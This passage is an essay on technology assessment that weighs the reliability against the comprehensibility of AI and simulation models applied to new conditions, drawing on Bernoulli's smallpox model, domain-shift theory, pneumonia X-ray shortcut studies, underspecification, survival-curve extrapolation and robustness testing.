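# Reliability and comprehensibility of AI and simulation models in new conditions: a value choice in technology assessment

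## What technology assessment is and how it depends on models

Technology assessment is research and advice by specialists on the consequences of technologies, meant to inform public decisions. The field grew up in the United States and Europe in the 1960s and 1970s. *Technology assessment*, from the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), describes the work as weighing the opportunities and risks of technical developments and drawing up recommendations. Assessments usually respond to problems that nobody intended. Grunwald's *Editorial* (2025) in the field's journal TATuP lists microplastics, nuclear waste and traffic noise among other examples. Assessors now do a good part of this work with computer models. Nobody can fully understand some of these models, and assessors often have to apply them to conditions in which they haven't been tested.

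Parliaments were the first large customers for technology assessment. The US Congress passed a Technology Assessment Act in 1972 and set up an Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. The German Bundestag decided in 1989 to set up its own office, and a European network of parliamentary offices followed in 1990. *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings et al., 2025), a collection of early German texts, recounts this history and describes the working scheme that Herbert Paschen proposed in 1975. In this scheme, which still guides the field, assessors define the problem, collect information, identify and evaluate the possible consequences, and derive options for action, sometimes with a recommendation. The parliament or agency that requested the assessment then makes the decision.

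### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Technology assessment deals mostly with things that have not happened yet. *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment* (Grunwald, 2025; first published in German in 1996) distinguishes two kinds of consequences. Some follow from a machine's design wherever it is used. A petrol engine emits carbon dioxide, for example, and an engineer can confirm this in a laboratory. Others depend on circumstances. Whether people drive more once engines burn less fuel depends on prices, habits and roads, and cannot be settled in a laboratory. These are usually the consequences a parliament wants to know about.

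Grunwald thinks assessors cannot reliably tell the parliament even how far to trust such a forecast. A statement about how reliable a forecast will be is itself a forecast, so it needs its own estimate of reliability, and so on without end. Taken alone, this argument seems too strong. Weather forecasters face the same regress, yet they know fairly well how often their rain forecasts come true, because they issue one every day and check it the next.

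More ordinary facts, which the essay also describes, prevent technology assessment from using that remedy. Each introduction of a technology is more or less a single case, so there is no series of repetitions to score. People react to forecasts, so a warning of traffic jams may keep drivers off the road. When an assessment compares several options, the government picks one, and nobody observes the consequences of the others. Grunwald and colleagues report that Gotthard Bechmann found the same problem in early warning. After a successful warning, no one can see whether the damage would have occurred at all. The difficulty is smaller for promises about what a technology will do. The technology can visibly fail to do what its promoters promised, and Grunwald counts claims of that sort as testable.

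He responds by asking for justification where no one can guarantee reliability. A listener can only believe or disbelieve a fortune-teller, even one who guesses right, whereas a scientific forecast comes with reasons that others can examine. Those reasons make it, in his words, "comprehensible to everyone". This is in some tension with his claim in the same essay that assessors owe decision-makers an account of how reliable their statements are, because the regress argument implies that they cannot dependably give one. He also leaves open what may count as a reason. A long record of correct results is a kind of reason, even when nobody can follow the calculation behind them.

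### Models as object and as tool

*Modeling for policy and technology assessment* (Kaminski, Gramelsberger and Scheer, 2023), the introduction to a special issue of TATuP, describes a "dual challenge". Assessors have to assess models, among other technologies, and they also use models to make their assessments.

Facial recognition in policing is an example of the model as object. In the same issue, Lou Therese Brandner and Simon David Hirsbrunner examine its fairness and warn that numerical measures of fairness can distract from how discrimination works in society. They also discuss the "AI chasm", the gap between performance in the laboratory and performance in use. The introduction's example is the failure of IBM's cancer-treatment system Watson Oncology in 2017. An example of the model as tool, also in the issue, is a study of the Ruhr region in western Germany by Johannes Weyer, Fabian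 Adelt and Marlon Philipp. They simulated how people there travel, tested policy measures on the simulated population, and found that different types of actor responded quite differently.

An assessor studying a police force's software can report any opacity as a finding. But if the assessor's own simulation is opaque, technology assessment inherits the opacity, as Kaminski and colleagues put it, and a parliament receives advice whose basis it cannot inspect.

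Technology assessment uses such tools mainly because they allow comparison. Once a model exists, its users can change a few settings and test one policy after another without harming anyone. They need this because only one of the options will ever be carried out. But by Grunwald's argument, nobody will ever check the runs for the rejected options against real outcomes. Kaminski and colleagues add that simulations often rest on oversimplified relations and neglect one-off events and the contingencies of human action, while their tidy numbers and pictures make them look more accurate than they are.

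### Smallpox in 1760

The difficulty is older than computers. In the eighteenth century, some doctors practised variolation, which meant deliberately infecting healthy people with material from a smallpox case. They hoped to cause a mild illness and lifelong immunity, but patients occasionally died. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli set out to calculate what a population would gain if variolation eliminated smallpox. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) reprints his memoir in English with a modern commentary.

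Bernoulli started from a life table by the astronomer Edmund Halley, which gives the number of people still alive at each age. He needed to know how many of them had never had smallpox. Let $\xi$ be the survivors at age $x$ and $s$ those among them whom the disease has not yet reached. Each year one in $n$ of these catches it, and one in $m$ of those who catch it dies. People leave the group $s$ by catching smallpox or by dying of something else, and from this Bernoulli derived

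$$s = \frac{m\,\xi}{(m-1)\,e^{x/n} + 1}.$$

Bernoulli set both $n$ and $m$ to 8. Of 1,300 newborns, 680 are alive at age eight, and according to the formula about 272 of them have not had smallpox. Over the following year, about 32 of these catch it and 4 die. He calculated the smallpox deaths year by year in this way and then removed them from the table. Without smallpox, 644 of the 1,300 would reach 25, compared with 565 with it, and life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months.

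The model's weak point was Bernoulli's assumption that the risk of infection and the risk of dying from it were both one eighth at every age. He had little choice, because doctors kept no registers of their patients by age, and he said openly that he was choosing the most probable hypotheses. In *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002) tested this assumption against eighteenth-century records from The Hague and data from Verona. They found that the risk of infection peaked at around age seven and the risk of dying from it was lowest at around fifteen.

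Jean le Rond d'Alembert attacked Bernoulli's memoir before the Paris Academy on 12 November 1760. According to the historical article *Collecting and comparing data*, he argued, among other objections, that nobody would risk dying from inoculation now to gain an average of a couple of years at some unknown time in the distant future. He was considering the individual's choice, while Bernoulli had calculated the benefit to the state, so neither different arithmetic nor better data on smallpox would have settled this part of their dispute.

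D'Alembert also worked out a rival method. He divided the recorded deaths from a disease at each age by the number of people alive at that age, then removed the resulting death rate from the life table. This requires no assumption about how people catch the disease. Dietz and Heesterbeek judge that d'Alembert's method is more widely applicable for this purpose and that Bernoulli's gives more insight into infectious disease. Both are easy enough to follow, so nobody in 1760 had to choose between a reliable calculation and a comprehensible one. But methods that stay close to the records already had different uses from models that represent the underlying process.

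### Reliability, robustness and the novel domain

Today's models fall roughly into two families. A *simulation model* calculates how a system develops from equations or rules that its builders wrote down. A weather model, for instance, calculates tomorrow's winds from today's using the laws of air motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* discusses one definition of a simulation as a process that imitates another process. In a *learned model*, a machine-learning program fits the decisive relation to data, without anyone writing it down. A face-recognition system, for instance, adjusts its internal numbers using many labelled photographs until its matches agree with the labels. Some models combine both approaches, and Kaminski and colleagues expect the combination to bring difficulties of its own.

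*Reliability* means how dependably a model gives results accurate enough for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Test accuracy is narrower, since it is only the share of correct answers on one set of cases. If a face-matching program errs on one pair of photographs in a hundred, that may be acceptable for a door lock that also asks for a code. But if the police use it to compare one suspect's picture with 100,000 registered faces, the same error rate produces about a thousand false matches, which makes the program too unreliable for that purpose. Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. A score from well-lit passport photographs is weak evidence at best of how well the program will work with night-time street cameras.

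Those street cameras are a *novel domain*, which means conditions of use that differ from the ones in which people built and tested the model, in ways that may affect its results. Before anyone has seen results from the new conditions, it is often unclear which differences matter. *Robustness* is the degree to which a model keeps its reliability under such a change. A program that does nearly as well at night as by day is robust to darkness, but it might still fail on old photographs.

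Bernoulli's model also had a novel domain, a country that inoculates. When part of the population is inoculated, smallpox has fewer people to spread through, so the risk to everyone else falls. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that at a coverage of about 80 per cent the disease could no longer maintain itself. Bernoulli's yearly risk of one in eight came from a world without general inoculation, so it would have become wrong as the policy took hold. Policy models are prone to this because policies are meant to change the conditions. Something similar can happen without any policy. Kaminski and colleagues recall that simulations before 1985 did not show the Antarctic ozone hole. On-site measurements revealed it, and models with better atmospheric chemistry came afterwards.

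### Comprehensibility and opacity

*Comprehensibility* is the degree to which a given audience can follow why a model gives its results. It depends on the audience because different readers need different explanations. In June 1760 readers of the *Mercure de France* received Bernoulli's argument without the mathematics, which suited them, but a mathematician could not have checked it. Even experts can struggle to follow a model. Dietz and Heesterbeek admit that they understood a terse paragraph by Bernoulli, on the number of people who had never had smallpox, only after deriving the same formula themselves. A model's builders and its users may also understand different things about it. The team behind a German forecast of intensive-care demand during the COVID-19 pandemic knew its code well, but worried that politicians would read the results like a weather forecast.

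*Opacity* is the lack of comprehensibility. It can come from secrecy, as when a company will not show how its face-matching software works, from a reader's lack of technical skill, or from the size of a calculation. In the standard account, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know this, given what human beings are like. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* paraphrases the idea as an inability, in practice or in principle, to survey or verify the steps from input to output.

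On this account, simulations are opaque too, even though their builders wrote every equation. Each step is simple and can be inspected, but there are too many steps for anyone to follow the whole computation. For example, a simulation that divides a region into a million cells, tracks ten quantities in each cell and updates them ten thousand times produces a hundred billion numbers. Checking one number a second, without a break, would take more than three thousand years.

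Simulations are only partly more transparent than AI. The builders of a simulation can say which relations they put in and defend each one, which the builders of a learned model usually cannot do for the relation their program has fitted. But neither group can trace by hand how a particular result came about. Teaching users more would reduce some of this opacity, but Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity, in both simulations and machine learning, does not come from people's limitations.

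### The question of priority

An assessor facing new conditions may therefore have to choose between a model that has an excellent test record but that nobody can understand, and a plainer model with a poorer record. Neither model has yet been tested in those conditions. Kaminski and colleagues ask, "is reliability something more important than comprehensibility?" They treat this as a question about the values of technology assessment and leave it open.

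Some would put reliability first. *Grounds for trust* (2019) defends the view that people may trust the results of simulations when the simulations are reliable processes, even if they are opaque. Others would put comprehensibility first, because citizens can contest advice only if they can follow it, and because understanding a model may be the only way to check it when it has no track record. Grunwald's demand for public justification is close to this view, though he did not write it as a ruling on opaque models. A third view is that the priority is a value choice, because wrongly trusting a model and wrongly rejecting it harm different people, and no measurement determines how much each harm should count. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. A fourth view is that evidence may settle the matter, since researchers can test in each field whether comprehensible models really are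 less accurate and whether their users really understand more. Some of these views are compatible, since a person can hold that weighing the harms is a value choice and still expect measurement to resolve most of the question in many cases.

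## Why a model's record does not carry over to new conditions

A good test record is often the best evidence an assessor has that a model is reliable. But to rely on that record in new conditions, the assessor also has to assume that certain things stay the same, and the record rarely supports that assumption. The problem takes different forms in learned models and in simulations.

### What a held-out test shows

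Suppose a team wants to train a model to detect pneumonia. The team collects 5,000 chest X-rays, each with a doctor's diagnosis, sets aside 1,000 at random, and trains the model on the other 4,000. It then runs the model on the 1,000 held-back images and counts the errors. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard et al., 2021) describes this routine as the main way developers build and deploy many of industry's best-known AI systems.

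If the model is wrong on 30 of the 1,000 images, its error rate on X-rays of this kind is probably between 2 and 4 per cent. This estimate relies only on the random choice of test images, so the method works just as well for a model that nobody understands.

It does assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases or, in statistical terms, that every case is an independent draw from one probability distribution. The random split ensures this for the 1,000 test images, but nothing ensures it for next year's patients or for those of another hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the test to a contract that covers the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. It does not cover other distributions. It also does not cover each group of patients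 separately, so an average error of 3 per cent is compatible with an error of 20 per cent in a small group.

The test cases must also have played no part in the model's design. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that much research on neural networks relies on a few famous datasets. A researcher who builds a model based on designs known to have done well on such a dataset can no longer, strictly speaking, use that dataset as unseen test data. Scorzato also warns against trusting the confidence score that many of these models attach to each answer. The score tends to be more overconfident the further an input is from the training data, so it may not show that conditions have changed.

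### How far the error can rise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what someone would have to know to put a ceiling on the error in a new domain. Their result is for models that answer yes or no. Leaving out a correction for limited samples, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda .$$

Here $h$ is the model, $S$ the old domain (the source) and $T$ the new one (the target). $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the model's error rates in the two domains, and $d(S,T)$ is a distance between their inputs. To find this distance, take any two models from the family the builders are choosing from, and compare how often they disagree with each other in the old domain and in the new one. The distance is twice the largest gap that any such pair produces. The last term, $\lambda$,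 belongs to the single model $h^*$ in the family that does best in both domains together, and is the sum of its two error rates:

$$\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*).$$

In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the distance, their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac12 d$ higher there than in the old domain. In the old domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these terms gives the bound.

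A held-out test measures the first term. Measuring the distance requires inputs from the new domain, such as X-rays from the new hospital, but no diagnoses, because we can check whether two models give different answers for an image without knowing the right one. Measuring $\lambda$ also requires right answers from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small $\lambda$ as the relevant case for their method, but the old data cannot confirm that $\lambda$ is small.

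*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the assumption can fail even if the inputs look identical. Suppose doctors at the second hospital record only severe pneumonia as pneumonia. If the X-rays there look just like those at the first hospital, the distance is zero. But a model that labels mild cases correctly at one hospital will mislabel them at the other, and all of this error is in $\lambda$.

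Technology assessment is often in a worse position than the second hospital. If the new domain is a country after a reform, no inputs from it exist yet, so the distance can't be measured either and only one of the three terms is known.

The bound is only a ceiling, and a high ceiling does not mean that the model will fail.

### Accidental cues

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well models that detect pneumonia on X-rays perform at hospitals they were not trained on. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. It measured the chance that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. A model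 trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai achieved 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the first figure reflected which hospital an image came from rather than signs of disease in the lungs. At Mount Sinai 34.2 per cent of the images were pneumonia cases, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH, so a rule based only on the hospital would have scored 0.861. A neural network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two. This cue does not help when all the images come from one hospital, and the joint model scored only 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

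The researchers then built artificial sets of patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the held-out score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the cue was responsible. A team picking the model with the best held-out score would therefore have picked one that relied more heavily on the cue.

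Performance was clearly worse outside the training hospitals in only three of five comparisons. A model fitted to data from Mount Sinai alone scored 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, but chance could explain the difference, as Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. These results also show how loose the bound can be. If a network can distinguish two hospitals almost perfectly, the distance between them is close to its maximum of 2, and the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent. The actual losses were much smaller. The bound is therefore more useful for listing what an assessor doesn't know than for estimating error rates.

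Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word *shortcut* for a rule that works on held-out data and fails on data that differ systematically. In their simplest demonstration, a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Three rules would have solved the task: the shape, the number of white pixels, or the position. The network used the position, and was reduced to guessing once the researchers moved the objects around. The held-out pictures had the same arrangement as the training pictures, so no held-out test could have distinguished the three rules. (The same authors tell of rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze. They were smelling the paint.)

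More data does not reliably remove such cues. Developers train large pathology models, called foundation models, on huge numbers of tissue images and then adapt them to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from, for instance through its staining method, and when models built on them mistook one cancer type for another, it was often because the image resembled others from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues later compared 20 such models and found that those with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

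*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can encode a cue without relying on it. To show reliance, researchers have to change the cue, leave the medical content alone, and see whether the model's answers change. Zech and colleagues came close to this by changing how common the disease was in each hospital's data.

Developers can weaken a cue once they know about it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training made every pathology model in the study more robust to differences between centres, with comparatively small changes in how well it separated tissue classes. This worked because the researchers knew stains and scanners were the problem. A cue that nobody has noticed is harder to deal with, and it could be something other than a mark on an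 image, such as the carbon dioxide level in a learned climate model.

### Equal scores, different models

The hospital cue improved the test score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, in which many models have practically the same test score and nothing in the fitting procedure favours the one that will work in new conditions. They call such a procedure *underspecified*. The model it produces then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the random choices it makes during training.

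Copies of the same model, trained with different random seeds, can perform almost equally well on a standard test but differ more in new conditions. Fifty copies of an image classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave hardly any indication of how well it would handle pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics also differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

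Comprehensible models can have the same problem. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models, which add up weighted genetic variants, to predict pressure inside the eye. All did about equally well on British patients. The models' ranking by performance on these patients was almost unrelated to their ranking on patients with other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

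Six years later, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same effect in a speech-recognition system based on a language model. They adapted the system six times, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings from the training collection, the six versions were within 0.04 percentage points of each other in the share of words they got wrong. On a different collection they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the version that had done best on the held-out recordings did worst. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the spread between versions was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of uncertainty usually given for a single version.

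Training on about twice as many hours of more varied speech reduced the effect without removing it. The study covers one family of models, in English, with only six runs, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems. It does suggest that when a supplier retrains its model, a public buyer cannot take an unchanged test score as evidence that the new version will be as robust as the old one.

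It is tempting to conclude that simpler models are safer, and sometimes they are. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, compare a linear model with a flexible one that has also picked up a curved relation, $g_S$, in the old domain. They assume that the linear part stays the same and that the curved part becomes $g_T$ in the new domain. The flexible model's average squared error there exceeds the linear model's by

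$$\|g_S\|^2 - 2\langle g_S, g_T\rangle ,$$

where the first term is the average square of the old curved part and $\langle g_S, g_T\rangle$ is the average product of the two curved parts. If the curve keeps its shape but only a fraction $a$ of its strength, this equals $(1-2a)\,\|g_S\|^2$. The linear model is therefore better if less than half of the curve survives the move, and the flexible one is better if more than half does. As Lin and colleagues say themselves, a linear model has no such protection if the relation that changes is the linear one. And a random split of the old data cannot reveal how much of the curve will survive.

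### Tuning and errors that cancel

Nobody building a simulation of pneumonia would include the hospital as an input by accident. But builders seldom know all the numbers in a simulation's equations. They set the unknown ones by *tuning*, which means trying values until the results match known data. Several sets of values may match the data equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemics. In a standard model, the number of infected people $I$ in a population of size $N$ changes at the rate

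$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ the rate of transmission and $D$ the number of days for which a patient is infectious. Early on almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data determine this difference and nothing else. Suppose infections are growing by 0.1 a day. This is compatible with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, in which case about 6 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak. It is equally compatible with $D = 20$ and $\beta = 0.15$, and then the peak is about 30 per cent. In the researchers' own runs, the forecast peaks lay orders of magnitude apart. They had generated the data from this very model, so the equations were perfectly correct.

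Epidemiologists can use other evidence to narrow the choice of $D$ and $\beta$ because both stand for things that exist outside the model. The builders of a neural network usually lack this option. Doctors can study how long patients remain infectious, and researchers can survey people about how many others they meet in a day. D'Amour and colleagues note that the modellers who advise governments use such information.

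Where no one has made these separate measurements, a model's errors may cancel unnoticed. For example, a model of a city's heating demand might assume that 40 units of heat escape through the walls and 60 through the windows, when the true figures are 60 and 40. Both total 100, so the model matches the city's gas bills every winter. If the city then considers new windows that would halve the heat lost through them, the model predicts a saving of 30 units, but the true saving would be 20. The new windows halve the model's error for the windows and leave its error for the walls unchanged, so the two no longer cancel. This is a problem for technology assessment, which uses models to predict the effect of changing one thing at a time.

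Better numbers would fix the heating model, but not a *structural error*, which is a wrong or missing relation. If people turn up the thermostat once heating becomes cheaper, and the model has no equation for this, then no values for the walls and windows will make it right in general. Its builders may still get a good match with past bills by tuning the other numbers to compensate for the missing effect. They can also add an equation for the thermostat, but as Scorzato observes, such additions bring new assumptions and more parameters to fit, so part of the uncertainty moves from the model's structure to its numbers.

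### Whether anyone can verify a simulation

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. It argues that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, partly because natural systems are open. For example, rain, wells and unmapped cracks affect the groundwater under a waste site, and the modeller has only partial access to them. Another reason is that different models can give the same results, as in the example of the two epidemics.

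Oreskes and colleagues point out that a correct prediction does not prove that a model is correct. Suppose a groundwater model predicts that the water in a test well will stand at 12 metres, and it does. A wrong model could have given the same figure, so concluding that the model is correct would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Agreement with observations confirms a model to some degree, but never completely. They conclude that people can judge models only relative to one another, that a model's predictive value is always open to question, and that models are mainly useful as heuristics, or aids to thinking.

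In a paper on ecology, Rykiel (1996) found that some authors considered model validation essential and others considered it impossible. Part of the disagreement is about what "validated" means. If it means proven true, Oreskes and colleagues are right that no model can be validated, but neither can any other theory about the world, including those that engineers use to build bridges. If it means reliable for a stated purpose and range of conditions, people validate models all the time. Even in this weaker sense, validation does not cover a new domain, because the domain lies outside that range.

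Scorzato extends the logical point to learned models. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, however large, and every estimate of error rests on assumptions that no data can fully justify. He mentions that Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists discovered that they do not always hold. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues, by contrast, use Newton's mechanics as an example of a theory that remained valid far beyond the domain it came from. They compare it with the older astronomy of epicycles, which described the planets' motions with circles upon circles and predicted them very well without explaining much.

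Both are right about Newton. The logical argument applies equally to all models, so it gives an assessor no reason to distrust one more than another. But the reasons for expecting a relation to hold in new conditions can be better for some models than for others. Astronomers had good reasons to expect gravity to work the same way on a planet that nobody had yet seen, whereas nobody ever had a good reason to expect pneumonia to be as common in Indiana as at Mount Sinai.

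### Small errors in the equations

Some philosophers think that even a nearly correct simulation can be useless for forecasting. In a made-up example, a model predicts the fish population of a pond using $x_{\text{next}} = 4x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the population as a share of the most the pond can hold. The fish multiply when they are few and crash when they are crowded. In the pond itself, a small additional effect multiplies each result by $(1 - 0.01x)$, which lowers it by at most 1 per cent. Starting from 0.3, the model gives 0.994 after three steps, close to the pond's 0.988, but after eight steps it gives 0.45 when the pond's value is 0.11.

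In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting point grows until the forecast is worthless (the "butterfly effect"). Forecasters deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* (Frigg and colleagues, 2014) argues that this remedy isn't available when the equations are wrong, and that structural error therefore leaves forecasters worse off than chaos does. All the runs share the same mistake, so the probabilities may be wrong too. The literature calls this the hawkmoth effect, though according to *Climate modelling and structural stability* it uses the term rather loosely. Critics of UKCP09, a set of climate projections for the United Kingdom, have also used the argument.

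Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). They grant that errors in a model's structure seem, in some cases, to destroy a forecast's skill faster than ordinary chaos does, but they question how common such cases are. Frigg and Smith answer in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, meaning roughly that a slight change in the equations can produce a different kind of behaviour, then structural error limits in principle how useful the model's probability forecasts can be for decisions.

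In this form the claim is hard to fault but less alarming, because it leaves open which of the models that governments use are unstable in this way and how soon the damage would appear. The fish pond example proves that the effect is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Weather models surely contain structural errors, yet forecasters' daily checks show that their forecasts are useful for several days ahead. Climate projections describe averages over decades, and an error that ruins the forecast for a single day need not ruin those averages. But nobody can yet check a projection for 2080 against the outcome, so this reassurance has to rest more on physical arguments than on a record of accuracy.

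### Two survival curves

Health technology assessors advise health services on whether to pay for new treatments, and they routinely have to forecast beyond their data. A trial may follow patients for three years, but the health service wants to know how long they will live, so assessors fit a curve to the trial data and extend it.

Suppose that 80 per cent of patients on a new drug are alive after one year and 50 per cent after three. Two common types of curve are the Weibull and the log-logistic. With $t$ in years, the share of patients still alive is

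$$S_W(t) = e^{-a\,t^{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_L(t) = \frac{1}{1 + b\,t^{m}} .$$

Each curve has two parameters, so the two results of the trial determine it. For the Weibull curve, 80 per cent at one year gives $a = -\ln 0.8 = 0.223$, and 50 per cent at three years gives $3^k = \ln 0.5/\ln 0.8 = 3.106$, so $k = 1.032$. For the log-logistic curve, the same two results give $b = 0.25$ and $3^m = 4$, so $m = 1.262$.

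| Years since start of treatment | Alive, Weibull | Alive, log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 8.4% |

At two years, the survival curves differ by less than one percentage point. In a trial with 300 patients, chance alone typically shifts the share alive at two years by nearly three points, so the trial cannot realistically show which curve is right. But at ten years one curve predicts twice as many survivors as the other, and at twenty years more than ten times as many.

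The difference between the curves affects the estimated cost of an extra year of life. Over twenty years, patients on the new drug live 4.2 years on average under the Weibull curve and 5.4 under the log-logistic. Suppose the drug costs €60,000 more per patient than the old treatment, on which patients live 3.2 years on average over the same period. Each extra year of life then costs about €60,000 under the Weibull curve and about €27,000 under the log-logistic. A health service could easily reject the drug at the first figure and accept it at the second.

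Opacity does not cause the difficulty, since both formulas fit on one line and anyone with a calculator can check them. Being able to read the formulas does help an assessor work out what each implies about the patients. The Weibull curve implies that survivors continue to die at nearly the same rate, about 25 deaths per 100 patients per year in the tenth year. Under the log-logistic curve, the rate has fallen to about 10 by then and keeps falling, as it would if the drug had cured some of the patients. The assessor can ask doctors who know the disease whether the drug does cure anyone. Longer follow-up would answer this more dependably, but the health service has to decide before then.

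## What robustness tests can show before outcomes are known

A health service that cannot wait ten years for survival data can still test its model now. Tests differ in how far they extend beyond the model's record. Checks of the program cover only the program itself, while comparisons between separately built models can cover conditions that have never occurred. But a pass in those comparisons depends more heavily on assumptions, because there are no real outcomes to check against.

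### Checking the program

The most basic check is whether the computer correctly solves the builders' equations. Engineers call this verification, using the word in a much narrower sense than the one Oreskes and colleagues attacked. The builders run the program on a problem with a known exact answer, then make the time steps smaller and see whether the error shrinks as it should.

A quantity that starts at 1 and decays according to $dx/dt = -x$ has the exact value $e^{-1} = 0.3679$ after one unit of time. The simplest numerical method gives $0.9^{10} = 0.3487$ with ten steps and $0.95^{20} = 0.3585$ with twenty. Halving the step roughly halves the error, from 0.0192 to 0.0094, as it should with this method. If the error had stayed the same, the program would probably contain a mistake.

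Such checks catch many mistakes but cannot cover everything. *Grounds for trust* cites John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue that nobody can test every path through a piece of software within a human timescale. A program with only 60 independent yes-or-no branches has $2^{60}$ paths, and testing a million of them a second would take more than 36,000 years.

A program with no coding errors can still solve the wrong equations. The heating model that mixed up heat losses through walls and windows would pass every check of this kind.

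### Forecasting the past

In a *hindcast*, the builders fit the model to data up to 2012, say, then let it forecast 2013 to 2019 and compare the forecast with what happened. The result means little without a benchmark. Suppose a model's forecasts of a country's electricity use a year ahead are off by 3 per cent on average. That sounds good, but if electricity use changes by only 2 per cent a year, anyone who repeats last year's figure does better. Forecasters express this as a skill score,

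$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{simple}}} = 1 - \frac{3}{2} = -0.5 ,$$

where $E$ is the average error and a negative score means that the model is worse than the simple rule.

A good score is evidence that the model copes with the kinds of change that took place in the withheld years. If little changed in those years, the test was easy. The withheld years, like Scorzato's famous datasets, are also seldom truly unseen, because the model's builders usually know what happened in them. Publishing a forecast before the event avoids this problem, but the forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known.

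### Leaving out whole groups

A team with data from ten hospitals can train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each hospital has been left out once. This can expose hospital-specific cues like the one Zech and colleagues found. A random split could not have exposed that cue, because it puts patients from every hospital in both the training and test data. Teams can leave out regions or years in the same way.

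The strength of the evidence from a passed test depends more on the number of hospitals than on the number of patients. Suppose none of the ten hospitals had an error rate above 6 per cent. If an eleventh is effectively a random draw from the same population of hospitals, the chance that it has the highest error rate of the eleven is roughly 1 in 11. Another ten thousand X-rays from the first ten would hardly change this. The figure does not apply if the eleventh hospital is in a country with different diseases and machines, because it is then not a random draw from that population.

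The test is more informative if the team leaves out the cases most like the conditions it is worried about. A planner who wants to know how people will travel when petrol costs €3 a litre can leave out the years when it was most expensive. If a model fitted to prices of up to €1.60 correctly forecasts travel at €2, its forecasts have held at a price 25 per cent above any in its data. The policy's €3 price would still be 50 per cent higher than that. Weather researchers run a similar test when they score models only on record-breaking events.

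### Altered inputs

Testers can also create new conditions. They can blur an X-ray, darken it or remove the hospital's markings, and they still know the right answer because the patient's diagnosis hasn't changed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) warns drug companies that an AI model may give a materially different result when the same input arrives in even a slightly different format.

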